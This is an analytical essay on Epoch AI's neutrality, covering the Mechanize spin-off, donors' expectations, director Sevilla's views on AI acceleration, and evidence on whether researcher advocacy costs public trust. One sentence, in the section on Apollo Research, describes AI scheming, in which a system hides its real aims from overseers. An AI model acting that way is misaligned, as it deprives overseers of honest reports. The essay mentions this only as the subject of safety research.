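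Epoch's own policy is looser. Sevilla wrote that when staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, "we might negotiate deals with them at a fair price". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had wondered whether Mechanize would need to pay for Epoch's benchmarks. Sevilla did not say in his statement whether Epoch and Mechanize had made any such deal. A fair price would stop former staff from getting charitable work cheaply, but it would not satisfy people who object to the use itself, and it would give Epoch income from a product designed to advance AI. Epoch already lists its clients, and it could list these sales too.

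### What donors expected

Many effective altruists had thought of Epoch as a safety organization, with some reason. In February 2023 Epoch asked them for enough money to last until September 2025, and it was still recruiting among them in December 2024. Outsiders were also unsure what Epoch was, and Dyos called it an "industry watchdog".

Defenders replied that Epoch had never promised to serve the safety cause, and that forecasts and benchmarks are obviously useful to people who want faster AI. The founders had also been open about their opinions. Barnett and Erdil had recorded a long debate in which one listener thought they came close to mocking the standard arguments about AI risk. Barnett said that, as far as he knew, the grant that paid him had no condition about slowing AI, and he denied owing permanent loyalty to the views of a former employer's donors.

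Sevilla's own account gives the critics some support. He wrote that he had co-founded Epoch "to get more evidence on AI and AI risk", and had become more skeptical of the risk as he learned more. So Epoch may have raised money when its leader held one view and spent it when he held another. One commenter suggested that such an organization might have a duty to offer unspent grants back to donors or pass them on to other groups. By this reasoning, a progressive campaign that turned moderate should not spend progressives' donations on its new message. The commenter thought that Epoch's change was smaller, though, and that its donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Another asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has shifted its focus to AI, would owe refunds too.

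Donors have the strongest case for a refund when they paid for advocacy, because a change of view then changes what they get. Donors who paid for data have a complaint only if the data became worse or Epoch began to choose different questions. Epoch's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, does not seem to feel cheated, though smaller donors may. One critic had predicted that Mechanize would make it harder for Epoch to raise money, but eighteen months after the launch Coefficient Giving made the biggest grant in Epoch's history.

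### Apollo Research and the appearance of endorsement

Epoch reposted the launch announcement on X and wished the founders luck, which some readers took as tacit approval. In June Sevilla wrote that Epoch was "not a company incubator", and that its staff had gone on to start organizations based on very different beliefs about AI. Besides Mechanize, he gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, an Epoch co-founder who left to create Apollo Research. Apollo works on AI safety, including scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its overseers.

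People with opposite views have worked at Epoch and left to act on them, but their departures don't necessarily offset each other. The associate director and three colleagues left for Mechanize, whose product makes AI more capable, while Apollo's work addresses a danger that many of Epoch's donors already worried about.

Wishing departing colleagues well does not commit Epoch to any position. The repost is harder to defend, because an organization that calls itself neutral used its account to share an advertisement for full automation. Sharing it would be reasonable if Epoch gave the same publicity to safety groups founded by its staff.

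### Hiring and promotion

Some critics concluded that forecasting organizations should be more careful about whom they hire. The Epoch employee replied that this would lead to an intellectual bubble, and that the safety community would be worse off relying only on forecasts from committed safety advocates. The main critic agreed that a range of viewpoints helps counter bias, but wanted to avoid people who would use their knowledge to profit from speeding up AI. Another participant asked what a "diversity of viewpoints" could mean if it excluded anyone who might do something the funder thought harmful.

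Others blamed Epoch's leadership instead. They thought it should have avoided projects such as testing how well AI uses computers, and should not have given Besiroglu the power to start them. They argued that a good researcher can be a poor judge of which projects to take on, and that organizations often don't promote such people to management. But Epoch had no promotion to withhold from Besiroglu, who had been associate director since its public launch.

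Choosing staff by their opinions on AI would have harmed Epoch's neutrality more than Mechanize did, since readers on different sides trust its work partly because its staff disagree. A rule about conduct would help more. Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch for about another month after announcing a company that would sell its products to AI labs, whose models Epoch tests. They may only have been handing over their work, but this was a conflict of interest whatever one thinks about AI risk, and screening opinions more strictly would not have addressed it.

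### Sevilla's own views

The argument over Mechanize also drew attention to the views of Epoch's leader, Sevilla, who summarized them on X that April. His median date for nearly full automation of society was 2045, and he expected very significant benefits by 2030. He put the chance that AI ends up "net bad for humans" at 15%. He was not very concerned about a violent takeover by AI. He worried more about a few people gaining too much power, and about gradual disempowerment, in which humanity loses influence as AI takes over more of what people do.

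Sevilla supported faster AI development on balance, so that people could benefit sooner. He opposed export controls and other policies that treat AI as a military technology, and wanted many groups to develop AI. Unlike Erdil, he thought robust alignment, meaning AI systems that dependably pursue the goals people intend, was unlikely. He holds a personal position on both questions that Epoch leaves open, but stressed that his views differed from those of his employees and of Epoch itself.

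One of his reasons caused a separate dispute. "I selfishly care about me, my friends and family benefitting from AI," he wrote, adding that for some older relatives it might matter greatly whether rapid growth came in 10 years or in 20. He said he would not endanger them, himself and the current generation for a small reduction in long-term risk, but that such a decision should not be his alone.

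Sevilla said he would refuse a hypothetical 100-year delay that cut the risk of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably die in the meantime. He would seriously consider a delay that cut the risk by a factor of 100, to 0.15%. The two offers differ by less than one percentage point, so his figures are better read as a sign of his reluctance to wait than as a careful calculation. He did not think the world faced such a choice.

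Critics said that effective altruism asks people to give everyone's interests equal weight, and that someone whose work on AI could expose strangers to risk should be impartial in that work, much as a politician should not favor a parent over other constituents. Defenders answered that almost everyone cares more about the people they love, and that nobody objects when a politician promises a better world for their children. They argued that because Sevilla cannot speed up AI for his relatives alone, he is in effect giving more weight to people alive today than to future generations, which many people would accept.

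The defenders are right that Sevilla has no private benefit to gain. But the critics had a good answer: people alive today also have different interests from one another. Someone aged 70 has more reason than someone aged 10 to accept a risky shortcut to better medicine, so a person thinking mainly of elderly relatives may accept too much risk on behalf of children. This is an objection to Sevilla's judgment about the pace of AI, which Epoch does not set. Sevilla denied that he worked at Epoch for selfish reasons, saying he had turned down chances to join major AI labs because he thought Epoch's work did more good.

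### Does existential risk motivate his work?

People who knew Sevilla's writing also disagreed about whether he was trying to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some argued from his remarks about delay that if he would not give up faster growth for a small reduction in the risk, reducing it could not be among his main reasons for running Epoch. Others replied that people can care about several things at once, and that hardly anyone would sacrifice their life for a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. They also noted that Sevilla worries about gradual disempowerment, which many safety researchers count as an existential risk.

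One defender went further and said that Sevilla put existential risk at 15% or more. Sevilla's post does not support this. AI could be net bad for humans, for instance by entrenching a few powerful people for decades, without ending humanity or permanently ruining its future. So his estimate of existential risk could be well below 15%.

A third reading fits Sevilla's statements best. On this reading, he thinks informing people about an important technology is likely to do good, and he does not base Epoch's work on a more specific theory of how it will reduce a particular danger. This is close to Epoch's public case for neutrality, and it explains why both sides could find support in what he wrote. It also means that donors who give specifically to reduce existential risk should not assume he ranks projects as they would.

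### Whether open views help readers

If Sevilla kept his opinions to himself, he would still hold them, and readers would be less likely to spot their influence. Because he has said that he opposes export controls, readers can look closely at how Epoch describes the effects of those controls. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both rely on Epoch's data, although Sevilla disagrees with both.

This check works well for published figures but poorly for decisions that outsiders never see, such as which projects to drop. Epoch's leaders make most of those decisions, so their opinions can affect which reports exist, while a junior researcher's opinion affects one report. Disagreement among Epoch's staff therefore offers less protection for these decisions than it seems to. In April 2025, the director and the associate director both favored faster AI development.

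Readers may also have trouble finding the leaders' views. Sevilla said he had changed his mind often and that reporting every change took a lot of time. His fullest statement was a set of posts on X, which someone reading an Epoch report on chip exports would be unlikely to see. Epoch could make the check much easier by publishing a short, dated summary of its leaders' views on its website, separate from its findings.

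## Whether measuring AI is enough, or researchers should advocate

Epoch's researchers may be doing the wrong job even if every figure they publish is right. Some people who worry about AI think there are plenty of measurements and too few people telling governments what to do about them. Others fear that good measurements mostly help the companies building AI and their investors.

### Experts who explain

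METR, which tests how dangerous AI models are, also avoids campaigning. In a forum discussion, a staff member described its approach as "be boring and neutral and straightforward, aim to explain not persuade". METR wants to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. The reasoning is that an independent group with few conflicts of interest can advise governments and act as a counterweight to AI companies, partly by finding flaws the companies missed in safety measures. Political will may also rise sharply, and officials will then need experts they already trust.

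METR tries to be neutral in how it talks about the danger it has chosen to prevent, whereas Epoch takes no position on whether faster AI progress is good. A government that thinks AI's risks are exaggerated therefore has less reason to discount Epoch's work than METR's. But METR can say what its results are for, and one critic of its strategy was pleased that its staff had begun to call publicly for regulation.

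Wanting to be neutral can also keep experts quiet. Beth Barnes of METR listed several things that deter researchers and lab employees from criticizing AI companies over safety, including confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over people who work with them, and a "general desire to be researchers / neutral experts rather than an advocacy group". That last reason is worrying, because a true criticism does not become advocacy just because a company dislikes it. Epoch's rule allows such criticism, and Epoch published a score for o3 well below the one OpenAI had announced.

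Measurements also don't produce restraint unless someone is willing to act on them. From about 2023, much of the AI safety field worked on tests meant to trigger promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will stop until we have fixed that". One critic later called this a huge waste of resources, because no company or country had really bound itself. A defender replied that the tests had other uses, and that politicians had shown even less interest in slowing AI immediately.

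### Too few advocates

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He used organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to sort people by job title, counting fellows and policy analysts as researchers, for example, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers' time between the two groups and left out government employees, technical safety researchers and anyone who seemed to oppose all AI governance.

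The count has weaknesses. Green-Lowe relied on snap judgments about who belonged, and he did not publish the list, so outsiders cannot easily check it. He also had a stake in the answer, since most of the field's big donors had turned down his group. But the cases he describes don't change the ratio much. He left out Epoch's 22 employees because most of their research predicts trends rather than analyzing how to govern AI. Counting them all as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0. Counting all ten people at his own group as advocates would lower it to 3.1. Even after allowing for the advocacy that researchers do, he got a ratio of almost three to one.

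Green-Lowe also compared how much each kind of work can accomplish, since a ratio alone cannot show which group is more useful. He likened researchers to surveyors. A surveyor is valuable to a thousand builders but not to two, and he thinks governance research has too many surveyors. He ranked work by how many steps it is from changing AI companies' incentives. Pressing officials to adopt a policy is one step away, drafting the policy is two, arguing about where to set a compute threshold is three, and general predictions about AI, which include most of Epoch's work, are at least four.

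This arithmetic works only if advocates are the main users of the research. Green-Lowe says that the first person to study which curable diseases are neglected would have enormous leverage, because a million doctors and nurses could use the results. Epoch resembles that case more than the two-hundredth paper on AI risk, because it was early to its subject and officials, journalists and companies all use its data. Its wide readership is a good answer to Green-Lowe, but it also makes the worry about investors and AI companies more serious.

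Charbel-Raphael, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, made a similar case in 2026, based partly on meetings with officials, and suggested one advocate per researcher, or even three. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed unusual skill at hacking, officials asked whether it was just hype, and Charbel-Raphael had to assure them that the underlying trend was real. This supports the case for advocates, since the evidence alone had not convinced the officials. But the officials also needed someone they trusted to interpret the evidence, and METR and Epoch want that job.

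The evidence that advocacy works is thin too. Charbel-Raphael points to one campaigner in Canada who got a cross-party group of members of parliament to sign a statement and set off hearings on superintelligence. But Broockman and Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Charbel-Raphael concludes that advocates must repeat themselves, which is an argument for having more advocates.

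Charbel-Raphael also accepts that open advocates can lose their invitations to technical and diplomatic meetings, and proposes that some groups work inside institutions while others press from outside. This argument supports moving money and people towards advocacy, but it doesn't require Epoch to start advocating. *AI 2027*, which drew on Epoch's data, shows how this division of labour can work. The US vice president reportedly read it, although one commenter warned that this was still a long way from changing what his administration did.

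### Who benefits from a trend line

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) argues that general measurements of AI's abilities may increase existential risk. Its main example is METR's time horizon graph, which plots how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI models can complete. It also names Epoch among the organizations with the same problem. Its author had built a task for METR's tests and was "less proud" of such work in hindsight.

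The essay argues that information can do net harm if it helps the AI industry more than the public, because companies and investors profit from automation while everyone else bears much of the risk. It looks at who used the graph. The New York Times reported that both optimists and people who feared catastrophe had seized on it. The Atlantic used it as evidence that AI was not a bubble. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR when they wrote that the growing ability of AI agents to complete long tasks was the exponential trend most worth betting on.

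The essay also compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore called it "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chipmakers feared falling behind and invested enough to keep up with it. AI companies could treat a capability trend the same way, even if none of them trained on the tests.

One reply to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* pointed out that METR released the graph in March 2025, so it could not have affected the models already on it. That is right about the earlier trend but leaves open whether the graph has affected models since. The commenter also argued that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute, are closer to physics than to Moore's law because they don't depend on anyone's will. But somebody has to decide to buy the compute. Sevilla told Filan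 in 2024 that training compute was growing about fourfold a year while hardware efficiency improved by only about 35%, mainly because of greater spending. Investors' expectations therefore affect the trend.

The essay's argument about what the public gains is weaker. It says that people who use AI every day already have a good idea of what it can do, though most are about six months behind. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every seven months, the figure the Sequoia partners cited, someone six months behind would underestimate that length by a factor of 1.8. The essay also concedes that governments seem to learn from such work and probably serve their citizens better than companies do.

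It also doesn't show that the graph caused any investment. Investors can also see AI companies' revenue and try the products, and a venture firm may cite a chart to support an investment it has already made. Still, Epoch sells research to an investment arm of Sequoia, so investors are among its intended readers.

The essay recommends more tests that reflect a view of how AI should develop. Its example is a test of how easily people can monitor a model, which reflects the view that models should be easier to monitor. Epoch could run such a test without recommending any policy, because it already chooses its questions based on what it thinks matters.

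### Sevilla's answer on acceleration

Sevilla told Filan that Epoch's research might speed up AI somewhat, but that companies already knew much of it and the public would be better prepared. He was also unsure whether speeding up AI would be bad. Some days he thought society would benefit from more time, and other days he thought it should move faster, partly to get AI that could help solve the safety problem.

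Filan then asked whether Epoch might understand AI trends better than the companies do, just as skilled amateur forecasters sometimes rival intelligence analysts with secret information. Sevilla thought so to some extent, because Epoch was "focused on the forest, whereas companies are just focused on the trees". This seems to conflict with his reassurance that companies already know what Epoch publishes, but both can be true if companies know more about how to train a model and Epoch knows more about where the field is heading.

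But people need to know where the field is heading when they decide how much to spend. Sevilla's reassurance is about technical knowledge and has little bearing on investors, who do not know what the labs know. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath was a separate matter, because it gave one developer a private tool for testing its models.

### Whether better information leads to better decisions

Sevilla's case for Epoch rests on the belief that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average. One reader of Epoch AI's 2025 statement doubted this, saying that three well-informed Epoch staff had just made "an incredibly bad decision". The reader did not name the decision, but almost certainly meant founding Mechanize.

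Three people are too few to test a claim about averages, and founding Mechanize was a bad decision only if the critics are right about the risks. But the example shows a limit to what information can do. Mechanize's founders knew the trends as well as nearly anyone, and they still disagreed with their critics about how dangerous AI was and how much its benefits were worth. Better data on training compute would not have settled that disagreement, and it may have helped the founders choose a profitable business.

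The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person never expects to do worse by looking, before deciding, at evidence they can get without giving anything up. His proof covers one person deciding alone and does not extend to rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams that race to build powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close has a stronger reason to neglect safety than one that can only guess.

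The model leaves out governments and the public, whom Epoch most wants to inform and who could restrain the race. Shulman has since donated to Epoch, so he presumably does not see the result as a reason to condemn it. Sevilla's claim about averages is plausible if governments and the public learn more from Epoch than the racing companies do and then act on what they learn, but neither condition is certain.

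### The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold

When Filan asked which decisions Epoch had changed, Sevilla pointed to policymaking, citing the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Sevilla did not know how officials had chosen the number, but had "a big suspicion" that they had looked at Epoch's data and seen that no model had reached it, though companies might plausibly try within a year.

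The number fits that description, and Epoch was the best-known public source of such estimates. But 10²⁶ is the next round power of ten above the largest models of the time, so anyone who roughly knew their size could have picked it. Officials could also have asked the AI companies directly. Without an account from someone who drafted the order, the claim remains a reasonable guess by someone who has an interest in it being true.

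President Trump revoked the order about four weeks before Grok-3 passed the threshold, so Epoch may have helped set a threshold that no model in its data crossed while the order was in force. Even if Sevilla is right, Epoch's data influenced only the number officials chose. Other people had already persuaded them to regulate by compute, as Green-Lowe would have predicted.

### What advocacy costs in trust

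Scientists have argued for decades about whether researchers should advocate, relying mostly on what *Controversy matters* calls "assumptions and anecdote". Most of the experiments so far concern climate scientists.

Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. Each participant saw one of six versions, which ranged from a report of a finding to an endorsement of a specific policy. The scientist lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between versions. In a later experiment, scientists gained credibility by writing articles that suggested education campaigns, but the gain disappeared when they recommended regulation.

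An endorsement by the journal *Nature* did much more damage. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans and analyzed the 3,885 who supported Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Half read about *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Biden and half about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. The share who asked to read its articles on vaccines fell from 37% to 23%, and their trust in US scientists in general fell by about 0.15 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge rose by only 0.11 standard deviations. The endorsement did not noticeably change either group's opinion of the candidates.

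Participants answered right after reading about the endorsement, so the experiment may overstate the endorsement's lasting effect. The experiment also does not show how much trust *Nature* lost in 2020, since many people never heard about the endorsement.

More recent studies of activism find effects between these two. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked 491 Americans to compare two climate scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other gave interviews as a "neutral expert". Participants thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers usually call small. In a second study, with 636 people, a scientist who had been arrested at a protest also seemed less competent,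 and trust in the scientist's whole field fell.

*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found in a test of 2,856 Americans that a scientist endorsing or joining a protest did not reduce public support for oil and gas drilling. As Thürmer and colleagues note, joining the protest did not reduce the scientist's credibility any more than endorsing it did, but the study did not include a scientist who stayed out of the matter for comparison. The benefits of activism therefore look as uncertain as its drawbacks.

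### How far the experiments apply to Epoch

Recommending a policy would be closer to what Kotcher's scientist did than to what *Nature* did, because Epoch would not be telling anyone how to vote. AI is also less partisan than climate change in the United States. By Charbel-Raphael's count, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it by mid-2026. For these reasons, one moderate recommendation would probably do Epoch little harm.

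Other findings suggest a greater loss of trust. Among Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment, those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had fully expected one. Epoch has told everyone not to expect recommendations, so one would come as a surprise. When one scientist speaks out, readers can still trust that scientist's colleagues, but a recommendation from Epoch would carry the same name as its database and the work of staff who disagreed with the recommendation.

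None of the experiments tested the people who matter most to Epoch. Officials and analysts use its figures repeatedly and can check many of them, so they may care more about its record than its opinions. They may also have more to lose from a recommendation than someone answering a survey. Part of the concern in *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, is that advocacy damages a scientist's standing with other scientists. Surveys of the public do not measure that, or whether an AI company would still give early access to its models to a group that campaigned for regulating them.

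Researchers could also make joint statements that no single organization has to take responsibility for. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that the leading AI conference organize this process, on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors work towards agreement and record their dissent. Epoch could supply evidence to such a process and remain neutral. But the climate panel has produced six reports in 37 years, and AI policy would need a much faster process.

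Epoch's rule against advocacy is hardest to defend when a recommendation would directly serve its mission and lose it little trust. Sevilla told Filan that the world would be better if AI companies were more open about the resources they use in training. A law requiring AI companies to disclose their training compute would give everyone better data than Epoch's estimates. Some of Epoch's clients would dislike the idea, but people who want faster AI and people who want slower AI could both support it. Epoch's current policy allows it to publish the data such a law would reveal, but not to recommend passing the law.
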